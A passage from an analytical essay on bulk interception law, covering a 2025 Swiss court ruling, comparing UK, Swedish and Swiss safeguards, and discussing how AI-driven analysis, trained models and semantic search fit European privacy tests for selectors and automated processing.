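- The CEA can keep intercepted communications for up to five years and search them again with new selectors. The judges thought it extremely doubtful that people could foresee this "retrosearch" from the law.
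- The intelligence service files results without checking whether the original documents are accurate and relevant.
- Neither the CEA nor the intelligence service has to log every step, which makes it harder for anyone to review the operation later.
- No special procedure protects journalists' sources or communications between lawyers and clients.

The rules on transfers to other authorities had similar gaps. The law contained no special guarantees for journalistic material, and no independent body made even spot checks on individual transfers. The law also did not clearly oblige the CEA to stop a cable operation once the reasons for it no longer applied. One of the intelligence service's analysis systems can hold data for up to 45 years, which the Bundesverwaltungsgericht considered at least very close to unlimited storage. The court also found that the supervisors checked too few results,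 and that people who suspected interception had no effective remedy.

The judges then made the global assessment, and their reasoning shows more clearly than Strasbourg's how one safeguard can compensate for gaps in others. They accepted that judicial approval of cable operations partly made up for some gaps, including the lack of approval for strong selectors. This is reasonable, because judges who examine the results at renewal may notice an improper search. But approval of cable operations was not enough when radio interception needed no approval at all, supervision was weak, officials kept no complete logs and those affected had no remedy. The judges found that the regime as a whole violated Articles 8 and 10.

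### Five years to repair the law

Neither the CEA nor the intelligence service had argued that it could exclude particular people's data when collecting traffic. The only way to protect the claimants was therefore to stop the interception altogether. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht did not order this immediately, because a revision of the intelligence law was under way, the interception had practical value, and legislators could in principle correct the faults. The court gave them five years to do so from the day the judgment becomes final. If the system still violates the constitution or the Convention after that, interception must end. The Grand Chamber had set no such deadline for Britain or Sweden.

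The Federal Administrative Court's English summary, *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), says the parties could appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. They had 30 days, and it is unclear whether any of them appealed. Without an appeal, the five years would run until early 2031.

Digitale Gesellschaft, the association that won the case, argues in *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026) that legislators cannot repair the system. It accepts that Parliament could require logging, at least in theory, and could oblige the CEA to keep improving its filters. But it thinks that no approval procedure could identify precisely enough the rare cases that justify restoring someone's name, that nothing justifies giving findings to prosecutors, and that nobody could check the accuracy of data from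 mass surveillance.

The objection about prosecutors is one of principle, which a legislature could reasonably reject. The practical objection, about accuracy, seems overstated. The judges had complained about the results that the intelligence service files, which are a tiny fraction of what the CEA collects. Checking them would be expensive, but far less work than checking the whole flow.

Digitale Gesellschaft is more persuasive about the revision the government had already drafted, which would have lengthened the first approval of a cable operation from six months to twelve. The Swiss judges wanted to keep six months because a first application gives a court little evidence of whether the operation is necessary, and the court can properly check this only once there are results. They did not object to longer renewals.

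*Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (Netzwoche, 2025) reported that the government planned to present a bill in autumn 2026 to carry out the judgment. It is unclear whether it did so on time. Meanwhile, parliament was working on a bill to give the intelligence service more powers. The lower house backed it, and *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst* (Diemer, 2026) reported that the upper house did so in principle on 16 September 2026. This bill appears to be separate from the first. If so, both houses supported wider powers before they voted on the changes needed to carry out the judgment.

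Interception continued in the meantime. In August 2025, Digitale Gesellschaft asked the CEA what data it held about the association, to find out whether interception had affected it. The army's Cyber Command (Kommando Cyber), to which the CEA belongs, replied almost a year later in its *Verfügung vom 31.07.2026* (2026). A search had produced hits, but these might have been the association's own messages or only mentions of its name by other people.

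Kommando Cyber refused to disclose more. It argued that even one answer could reveal whether the CEA was tapping a particular provider, and that a group of people could send messages by many different routes, request their data, and use the replies to work out what the system misses. This is a serious argument for secrecy, but it would apply to almost any request, so little of the right of access remains unless a court or another independent body can see the withheld material.

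The hits also show how limited an earlier assurance was. In January 2018 the intelligence service had told the court that none of the claimants appeared in the relevant database in connection with an interception order. That may well have been true, but the service's databases contain only a fraction of what the CEA processes, so a person can appear in the earlier stages of interception without appearing in the last.

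### Which faults recur, and who tested the repairs

The table compares the main findings. A dash means that the judges did not count the matter among the regime's main faults.

| Safeguard | United Kingdom, under the 2000 Act | Sweden, before the 2024 reform | Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent authorisation | Missing | Adequate | Adequate for cables, missing for radio |
| Prior approval of strong selectors | Missing | – | No binding rule |
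| Protection of journalistic material | Inadequate | – | Missing |
| Transfers to foreign partners | – | No duty to consider privacy | Vague standard, no independent spot checks |
| Storage and deletion | – | No clear rule for non-personal material | Up to 45 years in one system |
| Supervision | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Later review | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

No fault appears in all three countries. Sweden and Switzerland failed because of weak later review, while the United Kingdom and Switzerland both had gaps in their safeguards for strong selectors and journalists. None of the three failed because its grounds for interception were too broad. The criteria that replaced the old lists of offences and categories of people have so far done little to restrict when a state may intercept, and have mainly restricted how it does so.

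Sweden fixed the faults in its system by legislation. The United Kingdom made most of its changes by statute and regulations but left the approval of strong selectors to operational procedures. This may be enough, because the Court had required only internal approval. Still, an agency can usually change a procedure more easily than Parliament can change an Act, and the United Kingdom had lost *Liberty* in 2008 partly because important rules were in internal manuals. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht was stricter and treated the absence of a binding rule on strong selectors as a fault.

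Neither of the Council of Europe's notices reports a test of the new rules in operation. The Council does not state, for example, how often British approvers turn down a request, and its confidence in Sweden concerns what officials will do later. The Swiss case shows why testing rules in practice matters. Swiss law already required the intelligence service to check personal data for accuracy and relevance before recording them, as Digitale Gesellschaft points out. Only by examining the service's practice did the judges discover that it was not applying this safeguard to intercepted material.

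AB-ND, the independent authority that oversees Swiss intelligence activities, also audited how the CEA stores and sorts cable data (AB-ND, 2025). It wanted to know whether the successive stages reduce the risk of keeping data without a legal basis. The audit covered the existing system, not the repairs that Parliament had yet to make.

### AI in the three processes

AI played little part in any of this. The Council of Europe does not mention it in either notice, and the Swiss judges did not discuss it in their overall assessment. The intelligence service had described to them a process that used fixed selectors, text matching and human analysts, much like the one the Grand Chamber had in mind.

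Some of the repairs assume the same division of labour. The British approval procedure applies when "an analyst intends to target" an identifiable person. If an AI agent chose its own selectors, GCHQ would have to decide whether the agent's choice triggers the procedure, and an approver might face far more requests than human analysts produce. Swiss retrosearch raises a different problem, because new software could find things in five years of stored communications that no text search would have found when the CEA collected them.

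The Swiss Parliament did discuss AI, but as a new power rather than something to control. According to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will dem Nachrichtendienst KI-Profiling erlauben* (2022, later updated), the lower house wanted to let the intelligence service use AI for profiling. A profile combines many pieces of information about a person, so an error in one can distort the whole. The same service had filed intercepted material without checking its accuracy and had no duty to log every step.

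## Whether analysis by a machine interferes with privacy

The Swiss judges could describe their country's search software because the intelligence service had to answer their questions. Outsiders know far less about how the British agencies use AI, and much of what they know comes from speeches. This matters because the 2021 test places the most serious intrusion late in the process, when an analyst reads the intercepted material. If software reads everything much earlier, the test works only if it treats that reading as an intrusion too.

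### What the agencies have disclosed

In a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. GCHQ wants to use them to improve existing algorithms, translate, and find "needles in haystacks" faster. Keast-Butler also mentioned new partnerships with the laboratories that build them. The full text of the lecture is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

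The heads of MI6 and the CIA gave a similar list of uses in 2024. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) quotes them as saying their agencies use AI to summarise, generate ideas and find "key information in a sea of data".

The agencies themselves have confirmed using AI to translate, to summarise and to search large holdings, but none of their statements mentions bulk interception. The large datasets GCHQ searches very probably include intercepted traffic, since collecting signals intelligence is its job, but the director did not say at which stage the AI works. The stage matters a great deal, because translating twenty messages an analyst has already opened adds little to the intrusion, whereas translating everything on a bearer so that analysts can search it in English means processing the words of a great many people whom no analyst will ever look at.

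Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* goes further on weaker evidence, and says so. The organisation relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practice and from what AI tools can do. It explains that nobody can use freedom of information law to get documents from the British agencies. It knew more about police forces, and inferred that the agencies might be doing something similar on a larger scale.

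On that basis, Privacy International concludes that the agencies probably have AI that can gauge the mood of a text, work out who is connected to whom, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets. These are sensible guesses, and at least some are probably right.

 

They are still claims about capability, and a capability may go unused or serve a purpose other than interception. Privacy International lists spending that makes large-scale analysis possible but doesn't show that it happens. In July 2025 the UK Government allocated an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in security technology, which may include AI. In 2021 the Financial Times reported a contract with Amazon Web Services to host the agencies' data. An inspector with access to classified systems can find out more. New Zealand's Inspector-General has reviewed both current and planned uses there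 in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026).

### What the two sides argued in 2021

In *Big Brother Watch*, the British Government did not deny that bulk interception interfered with the applicants' rights, but it told the European Court of Human Rights that the interference was slight until software selected a message for examination. By selection, it meant placing the message on an index from which an analyst could choose. Before that, the Government said, a message was either discarded almost at once or held for a few days at most in an "amorphous soup" of data. It argued that running selectors and queries over this data infringed people's rights only to "the most minimal degree".

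By taking this position, the Government implicitly accepted that an automated step can seriously affect someone's privacy, at least when it exposes a message to a possible human reader. Software builds the index, and an analyst may never open a particular item on it.

The applicants said the soup was really a "well organised and indexed library". They treated automated processing as an interference separate from interception, storage and examination. They argued that, given advances in machine learning, storage and processing could be highly intrusive even if nobody looked at any content or related communications data.

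The Court concluded in paragraph 330 that Article 8 applies at every stage, relying partly on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. It drew on that case and *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000) for the principle that storing private information is an interference even if the information, like a DNA profile, is in code that only computers and a few specialists can interpret. It also cited *S. and Marper* for the rule that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" when personal data undergo automatic processing.

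An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 8 by pointing out that no human has read a message. It is much less clear how serious the interference is. The rule from *S. and Marper* gives no way to compare a simple search for an email address with a model's assessment of the sender's state of mind.

The Court's ranking of the stages leaves room to argue that analysis by a machine interferes with privacy. It said that the need for safeguards is highest at the end, "where information about a particular person will be analysed" or an analyst examines content. Only the second half of that sentence mentions an analyst, so the first half, read literally, covers a model that analyses one person's data with nobody watching. The Court also cited the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which had said that the main interference occurs when agencies process stored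 personal data or gain access to them.

One weakness of the literal reading is that the judges probably had a human analyst in mind. The sentence describes the end of the process, and the Court had just defined the third stage as examination by an analyst. A later court could adopt the wider reading without contradicting paragraph 330, but it would be developing the law.

### Faces that match nobody

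An English court has come closer to addressing the problem in a case about cameras. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) discusses the case at length. The study comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

South Wales Police had used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Ed Bridges, who was within range of the cameras on two occasions, challenged its use. He argued on appeal that the lower court should have counted the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned. In 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument, though he won on other grounds. It thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and the same for each other person. Weighing these effects was "not a question of simple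 multiplication", it said, and a very small impact does not become weightier because other people experience it too.

On this approach, processing an unmatched face barely matters, and the real intrusion begins when the system flags someone and an officer looks. This resembles the British Government's argument about the soup. Critics reply that surveillance that is trivial for each person may still be disproportionate when it covers a whole city. Article 8 claims are badly suited to this complaint, since claimants must show an interference with their own rights. Parliament has been more willing to consider how many people are affected. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has special rules for bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest.

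The ruling also has a technical limit. The Welsh system checked whether each face was on a list and deleted those that were not. The Court of Appeal's reasoning suits software that searches traffic for a strong selector and discards the rest, because that software works in much the same way. But a trained model can draw a new conclusion about each person whose data it processes, which the Welsh system did not do.

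### Whether British safeguards cover a model that reads

Section 152 of the Investigatory Powers Act requires the selection of intercepted content or secondary data for examination to be "necessary and proportionate in all the circumstances". (Secondary data is the Act's term for roughly what the Court calls related communications data.) Janjeva and colleagues infer from the phrase "in all the circumstances" that an agency must reassess necessity and proportionality each time it selects previously intercepted data, whether people or automated techniques then examine it.

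That is a sensible reading, because the clause regulates selection and does not specify who or what does the examining. But British interception law developed with human readers in mind. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governed the regime that the Court reviewed in 2021, restricted when intercepted material could be "read, looked at or listened to" by "persons". If examination still has that older meaning, a model's reading is only a step before it.

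Much then depends on where in the process the agency uses the model. If it summarises messages already on the index, the safeguard works more or less as Parliament intended. Those messages have been through selection, so the agency must be able to justify their being there, and an analyst who opens the summary is plainly examining something.

If the model instead reads all the traffic on a bearer to decide what belongs on the index, the agency must justify each item the model selects. It is much less clear that the agency must justify reading everything else, because in the older sense of the words, nobody has examined those messages and nothing has selected them. This arrangement involves far more reading than the first but seems to receive less protection.

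The internal rules may have the same gap. Janjeva and colleagues note that handling arrangements, the rules on keeping and deleting material, may have been written with human processes in mind, although some of the lawyers and officials they interviewed put great weight on them. Privacy International also finds that the 2016 Act leaves "serious gaps" where AI is concerned. Expressly defining examination to include automated analysis of content would remove most of the doubt, but the agencies would then have to decide which of their many routine filters the definition covered.

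### Sparing people, or profiling them

The CETaS researchers held interviews and focus groups with 14 people between September 2022 and January 2023. The participants were from government agencies and law enforcement, or were lawyers outside government. They worked through three fictional scenarios as if they had to decide what was proportionate. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and consisted mostly of people close to the work, so the study is useful mainly for showing how such people reason.

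Lawyers disagreed about how far analysis by a machine intrudes on privacy. One government lawyer thought it important that the early stages of automated selection invade privacy without being "apparent to human consciousness". A law enforcement lawyer thought that a computer should do nothing a human would not be allowed to do, but that giving a permitted task to a computer was "perhaps" less intrusive than giving it to a person. The researchers left the question open.

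There are good arguments for the first lawyer's view. Much of what people fear from surveillance is another person knowing their secrets, which may lead to embarrassment, gossip or blackmail. Software that discards a message forms no opinion of its sender. Better software may also select fewer irrelevant messages, so that analysts open fewer of them, and an agency might even use it to collect less. Finding the same threats by having staff read messages at random would be far worse for privacy.

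But the benefit depends on how the agency sets the system. Earlier CETaS research, which Janjeva and colleagues quote, found that intelligence analysts consider missing something relevant the worst kind of error, and that they tolerate more false alarms when time is short or the stakes are high. An agency can respond to both pressures by flagging more messages. Analysts then see more innocent people's messages, so a technology that could have reduced intrusion increases it.

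The objection that seems strongest concerns the information the software keeps. Imagine that the email from Manchester to Karachi mentions a hospital appointment. A program looking for a known address finds no match and deletes the email, and nobody learns anything from it. A language model might instead label the sender as probably ill, short of money and close to a cousin who attends a particular mosque. The agency could delete the email and keep the labels. Anyone with access to the system could then look for potential informants by searching for people who are ill and short of money, even though no analyst has read the email.

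Fixed-term matching can be intrusive too. The European Court of Human Rights recorded that, until April 2017, software in the NSA's Upstream programme searched the content of internet traffic for messages that merely mentioned a target's selector. But the software produced information about messages containing a selector, not descriptions of everyone else whose traffic it searched.

Privacy International says combined data can reveal facts such as a person's political beliefs, health conditions, sexual preferences and financial status. It gives no figures for how often AI infers such facts correctly from intercepted traffic. Inaccurate inferences would still be a concern, because a false label can do as much harm as a true one and the person concerned has no chance to correct it.

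AI makes the problem larger by lowering the cost of analysis. Agencies used to have too few analysts to examine people who did not seem to matter. The shortage protected those people without any law requiring it, and AI weakens that protection. Privacy International compares the change to a shift from spearfishing to trawling, with agencies using data to predict threats where they used to investigate known ones. In bulk interception, that shift had already happened, because agencies were searching the traffic for unknown threats and the Court accepted this in 2021. AI now lets them find out more about each person whose communications they intercept.

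Some CETaS interviewees thought that processing data to enrich a general knowledge base was arguably less intrusive than using a tool to conclude something about a particular person in a live investigation. This is true when the data is processed, but it becomes less convincing if the knowledge base contains conclusions about individuals, because an investigator can look up those conclusions later.

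Janjeva and colleagues proposed a checklist for judging whether automated analysis is proportionate. It covers the datasets, the results, human inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and timelines and resources. Treating human inspection as one factor among six seems about right. Janjeva and colleagues also wanted agencies to track cumulative intrusion, since one system's output may feed into another. As a start, an agency could count its automated systems, map the connections between them and measure how fast its data processing grows. A count would not show how intrusive any system was, but without one an overseer would struggle to notice that several modest tools had together become a profiling system.

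### What the public accepts

The 2023 study also called for better evidence on the privacy people expect, and two of its three authors helped to provide some. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) combined a citizens' panel with a representative survey. According to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), the polling company interviewed 3,035 UK adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024 and weighted their answers by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation. It questioned another 519 people aged 18 to 24.

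Tech Monitor reported that 79% of adults supported the agencies collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, and 75% supported it for detecting foreign spies. People were warier of prediction. 28% opposed using personal data to train automated tools that predict behaviour, and according to Computer Weekly, only one in ten supported the use of predictive tools. These last two figures probably come from different questions, but even if they come from the same one, both can be correct if most people gave an answer in between.

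These results are better evidence of what people think about the purposes of analysis than of what they think about analysis by machines. A question that mentions terrorism encourages people to think about terrorists' data, but bulk interception mostly collects the data of people like the respondents. Majority opinion also could not settle the legal issue, because Article 8 protects even people whom the majority would happily see watched. Still, the wariness about prediction suggests that not everyone would be reassured to hear that only a computer reads their data. Oswald, who worked on both studies, told Computer Weekly that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and no one sees the data.

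### Whether intrusion still rises from stage to stage

The Court's account still holds for a person whose messages go through every stage of the process. It is worse for that person if an analyst reads the messages than if a model labels them, and worse still if the person appears in an intelligence report sent to a foreign government, because someone may act on the report.

For everyone else, intrusion can fail to increase from stage to stage as the Court expected. In the process the Court described, people whose messages were filtered out early lost very little privacy because the agency learned almost nothing about them. But if a model draws conclusions about all the senders on a bearer and the agency keeps those conclusions, most of these people suffer their most serious intrusion at the first or second stage, where the Court expected it to be slight. Across the population, the total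 intrusion at the early stages could easily outweigh that at the later ones, although *Bridges* suggests that English judges would be reluctant to add up the effects in this way.

Where an analysis falls on the scale should therefore depend on what the software produces about identifiable people and how long the agency keeps it. A filter that deletes what it does not need can stay at the bottom, however many messages it processes, but a model that stores inferences about named or traceable senders belongs near the top, even if it runs seconds after interception.

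The 2021 test can accommodate this fairly easily, since it already requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage. An agency could treat drawing inferences as a separate stage, as the applicants in effect proposed, and justify it before any analyst searched the results. It would then have to explain why it needed conclusions about people it had no reason to suspect, which is considerably harder than explaining why it needed a filter.

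## Choosing what to search for: selectors and trained models

An agency decides whose messages to examine closely mainly through its selectors. The European Court of Human Rights set out its rules for selectors in paragraphs 353 to 355 of *Big Brother Watch*. Those rules suit search terms that a person chooses individually and can justify, but a trained model does not search that way.

### Categories first, then individual selectors

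The British and Dutch Governments told the Court that having to explain selectors in an application would make bulk interception much less effective. GCHQ was using many thousands of them and sometimes had to change them quickly. The Court accepted that an agency may be unable to list every selector in advance, partly because some are just technical combinations of numbers or letters. It still required the authorisation to identify at least the types or categories of selectors.

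The Court did not say how narrow a category has to be. One category might be the email addresses of suspected arms dealers, and another might be queries that combine a language, a region and a kind of encryption. The authorising body can then judge whether searches in a category are necessary and proportionate without seeing each search.

Strong selectors linked to identifiable people need additional safeguards. The agency must justify each one as necessary and proportionate and record the justification "scrupulously". Before anyone uses the selector, a separate person or unit within the agency must objectively check the justification. The applicants had wanted independent approval of selectors and objective evidence of reasonable suspicion against anyone a selector singled out, but the Court required neither.

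Under the old British practice, an analyst adding a selector recorded the reason by choosing some text from a drop-down menu and then typing an explanation. For a strong selector, the analyst had to explain why the agency wanted the target's communications, how the selector related to the target's way of communicating, and why the search would not intrude too much on other people. An analyst interested in the friend in Karachi might have written that he was suspected of buying detonators, that he used this address to write to suppliers, and that nobody else used it.

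Complex queries also needed an explanation, but of the criteria rather than of a person. Selectors for finding or developing new targets could run for three months before a review. Analysts had to remove an address promptly if it turned out that the intended target was not using it.

The British Interception of Communications Commissioner wrote in 2016 that he "was impressed by the quality of the statements", but good statements did not make up for the lack of prior approval. The free text matters more than the drop-down menu, which invites stock answers. A colleague can read the text, check it against the evidence and object, for example, that the address belongs to the target's wife.

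Sweden's written rules were stricter. Its Foreign Intelligence Court approved the selectors or categories of selectors in each permit, and the signals agency could use a selector directly relating to a specific person only if this was of "exceptional importance". The statute's preparatory papers gave the example of a national crisis caused by an attack on vital computer systems, when the state must identify the attackers at once.

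In the Swedish case, the European Court of Human Rights regarded this as a relevant safeguard, although Sweden had not explained how its judges applied the phrase. The Court also admitted that the judges might struggle to assess proportionality if an application named only categories, listed several thousand selectors, or gave selectors as strings of numbers and letters. So even when the search terms are fixed, the people approving them may not understand much of what they approve. The Court accepted the arrangement because a permit at least sets limits that supervisors can enforce later.

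They need records to do that. When a Swedish analyst searched a collection containing personal data, the agency logged the selectors, the time, the analyst's name and the reason. The Court held that the law itself must require detailed logs, including all selectors used, and considered it a shortcoming that Sweden imposed this duty only in internal instructions.

### A model that scores every message

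Suppose an agency uses a trained model to look for planned attacks. The model gives every message on a bearer a score from 0 to 1, and those above 0.8 go on the index for analysts. There is no longer a list of selectors, so it is unclear what the authorisation should describe.

If the agency wrote in its application only that it will use a trained model, a judge would learn about as much as if it wrote that it will use search terms. Naming the subject the model is trained to detect, such as attack planning, would be better, but still close to wording the European Court of Human Rights has already criticised. British ministers used to certify what analysts could examine in phrases like "material providing intelligence on terrorism", which the Court found too imprecise to restrict access meaningfully.

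A useful category would need to include the data the model takes as input, the examples it was trained on, and the cut-off score at which a message goes on the index, because these determine who gets flagged. The cut-off is easy to overlook, but lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 might expose several times as many people's messages without changing the model, its purpose or the authorisation. A judge who approved all this would in effect be approving the whole model, which is harder than approving a kind of search term.

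It is also unclear what the analyst should write in the free-text box. The agency may have a good reason for using the model, but that one reason covers millions of separate decisions, and writing "It scored 0.93" would not explain why a particular message was selected.

Software can highlight the words that did most to raise a score, which sometimes gives an approver something to assess, such as the word "detonator". But a model may reach a high score by adding up dozens of weak signals, such as the hour, the length of the message and a few odd spellings, none of which would justify a search on its own. The highlighting also usually only approximates what the model did.

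For every flagged message, a language model could fill in the box instead, and it would probably write more fluently than a tired analyst. But its text might not describe what actually produced the score, so a supervisor could be impressed by the statements and learn very little from them.

Analysts may also act on a hunch and write a respectable justification afterwards. But a colleague can question the analyst, and a search with a fixed selector returns a message because it contains the address, so the reason for the result is certain. With a trained model, both the reason for searching and the reason for the result can be obscure.

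An agency might reply that results matter more than reasons, and that tests can show how often its model is right. This is a good argument for approving a category of search but a weaker one for targeting a person, because it shows only that messages like the one the model flagged have often mattered. The Court's rule on strong selectors requires a justification for the particular selector.

### A search by meaning

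Language models also let analysts search without matching words. The software turns each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the analyst's question and returns the messages whose lists are closest to the question's. A search for "people worried that customs will open a shipment" could find an email in Urdu that mentions neither customs nor a shipment.

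A search that starts from an analyst's written question is easier to fit into the 2021 test than a model that scores everything. The question is in ordinary language, so it can be recorded and a colleague can read it. The authorisation could name categories of question, such as those about the movement of weapons parts, and the analyst could explain why each question falls within one.

But the results of a search by meaning depend on more than the question. A search for an email address returns nothing if the address never appears, whereas a search by meaning can always return the closest messages it has, however irrelevant. The agency must therefore decide how close a match must be, or how many results to show. Two versions of the software may also rank the same messages differently. To repeat a search, an inspector would need to know the version and the cut-off as well as the question,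 but the old record contained only a selector and a reason.

An AI agent might follow the approved question with twenty more of its own. If the agency logs only the first one, the record will look complete but leave out most of the search.

### Finding a person without a strong selector

The strict rules apply to strong selectors linked to identifiable people, such as an email address, the Court's example. An analyst can now search by description instead. "The engineer who left the port authority in Karachi last spring to look after his father" contains no name, number or address, but may describe exactly one man.

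The duty of individual approval might not cover this search if read literally, but it should if read for its purpose, because the Court was concerned about the moment when an agency targets a particular person's communications. Wording from older British law would be useful here. It restricted searches of content by "a factor which is referable to an individual" known to be in the British Islands, and a description can be such a factor. The Swedish statute is less promising because it covers selectors "directly relating to" a specific person, and the official papers mention personal names, telephone numbers, and email or internet addresses.

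GCHQ's complex queries could already combine several criteria, and in the Swedish judgment the European Court of Human Rights noted that agencies may select communications by factors other than the sender's or recipient's identity. The Court did not require individual approval for all such searches. But a search with three or four criteria would often return a group of people, whereas a detailed question to a language model can narrow the group to one person.

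A trained model can also single out one person. Suppose a target abandons his email address, and the agency trains a model on his old messages to recognise his spelling and turns of phrase. The agency then uses the model to search for him under any new address. The model contains no strong selector in the usual sense, but its only purpose is to find one identifiable man, so it seems clear that the agency should justify it and have it approved as if it were his address.

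Searches for unknown people are harder because nobody can seek approval to target someone before knowing that the person exists, and an agency may learn this only from the search. A sensible rule would require individual approval whenever an analyst or an AI agent sets out to find a particular person, whatever form the search takes. If an open search turns up one person, the agency should get approval before searching again for information about that person. It would still have to decide when an agent's series of queries about a topic had become a search for a particular person.

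### The EU Court of Justice on automated analysis

The EU Court of Justice addressed automated analysis more directly in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided on 6 October 2020. The court considered a French law that let the state make telecoms companies automatically search all their customers' traffic and location data for signs of a terrorist threat. It had annulled the EU's Data Retention Directive in 2014, and Biltgen (2024) discusses both rulings.

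The judges in Luxembourg regarded the French searches as a particularly serious interference, because they covered everyone who used the networks, including people with no connection to terrorism. The Strasbourg judges were much less troubled by the early stages of bulk interception. The EU Court of Justice still allowed automated analysis, on these conditions:

- The state must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
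- The analysis may last only as long as is strictly necessary.
- A court or an independent administrative body, whose decisions are binding, must be able to review whether the threat exists and whether the state is keeping to the conditions.
- The models and criteria must be set in advance. They must be specific and reliable enough to identify people who might reasonably be suspected of taking part in terrorist offences.
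- They must not discriminate, and they must not rely solely on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health.
- A person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against the individual concerned.
- The authorities must regularly check that the models, criteria and databases are still reliable and up to date.
- They must publish general information about the analysis. If they identify someone from a match in order to look further, they must tell that person once doing so would no longer endanger their work.

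The fourth condition differs most from the Strasbourg test, which dropped the requirement of reasonable suspicion for bulk interception. The Luxembourg judges required the search to be good enough to produce reasonable suspicion, but they did not require suspicion beforehand, since that would have made the search pointless.

The ruling covered the French law because that law imposed duties on telecoms companies. EU law may not apply to an agency that taps a cable itself without imposing such duties, and neither the United Kingdom nor Switzerland is in the EU. For bulk interception, the conditions are therefore often an example to follow rather than binding law.

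### Fixed criteria and self-learning systems

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights league challenged a scheme for screening airline passengers at the EU Court of Justice. An EU directive requires airlines to hand over booking data, which national authorities compare with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* describes the aim as drawing up "risk profiles" with "dynamic" algorithms or pre-established models of behaviour. The criteria are meant to find people the authorities have not heard of, like a search of intercepted traffic for unknown threats. As EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) reported with regret, the court upheld the directive on 21 June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly.

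They read the word "pre-determined" as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. They also warned, in a passage that Zilgalvis (2025) quotes in training material on AI and the courts, that it might be impossible to understand why a program had arrived at a match. A reviewer would then have little to examine, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy.

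The criteria must also be targeted, proportionate and specific, and must aim at people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorist offences or serious crime. EU Reporter notes that the offences must have an objective link with air travel, even if only an indirect one. The authorities may not base the criteria on sensitive characteristics, and must avoid both direct and indirect discrimination. They must consider circumstances that point away from suspicion as well as towards it. They must also review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives. A person must check every match individually.

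The passenger need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. A court hearing the case must be able to examine the criteria, the program and the evidence, except where national security prevents it.

How much machine learning the ruling still allows is disputed. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable but considers it clear that the judges insisted on meaningful human involvement. On a narrow reading, they banned only systems that keep rewriting themselves, so an agency could train a model, freeze it, and have people approve every update. On a wide reading, the ruling comes close to banning machine learning for this purpose, because opacity is as much a problem in a frozen model as in a changing one.

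The narrow reading fits the wording of the prohibition better, but the wide one fits the reasons for it, which are hard to dismiss. Freezing a model lets an agency test it and know which version flagged a person, but does not explain why the person was flagged. A frozen model whose matches nobody can explain would probably fail, though the judgment does not quite say this. An agency might do better to use machine learning to suggest criteria, then have people write the useful ones down as ordinary rules. This would lose some accuracy, since trained models work well partly because they use patterns that people cannot easily put into words.

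The judges had no reason to consider AI agents in 2022. An agent changes its search criteria every time it writes a new question, even if the model behind it no longer learns. If nobody reviews the questions, this looks very much like what the ruling prohibits.

### How often a flag is right

Both courts' rules are harder to satisfy when very few of the messages matter. The figures below are invented, because no agency has published real ones for a trained model.

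Suppose that 100 million messages cross the tapped bearers and 1,000 of them matter. A model finds 90 per cent of those, which is 900, and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other 99,999,000, which is about 100,000. The analysts get about 100,900 flagged messages, of which roughly one in 112 matters.

Now suppose that the model wrongly flags only one in 100,000 irrelevant messages, a hundredth of the previous rate. It produces about 1,000 wrong flags and the same 900 right ones, so about 47 per cent of its flags are right.

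The general formula is short. If *p* is the share of messages that matter, *d* the share of those that the model detects and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as small as *pd*, which here is 0.9 in 100,000. A model that correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of irrelevant messages still wrongly flags 100 in 100,000, which is more than 100 times too many.

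An agency can also improve the result by searching fewer messages. Suppose a simple filter first discards 99 per cent of the irrelevant messages and, in the ideal case, none of the relevant ones. The original model, with its error rate of one in 1,000, then does as well as the much better one.

| Invented case | Irrelevant messages the model reads | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
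|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong flag in 1,000 | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| One wrong flag in 100,000 | 99,999,000 | about 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| One wrong flag in 1,000, after a filter | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

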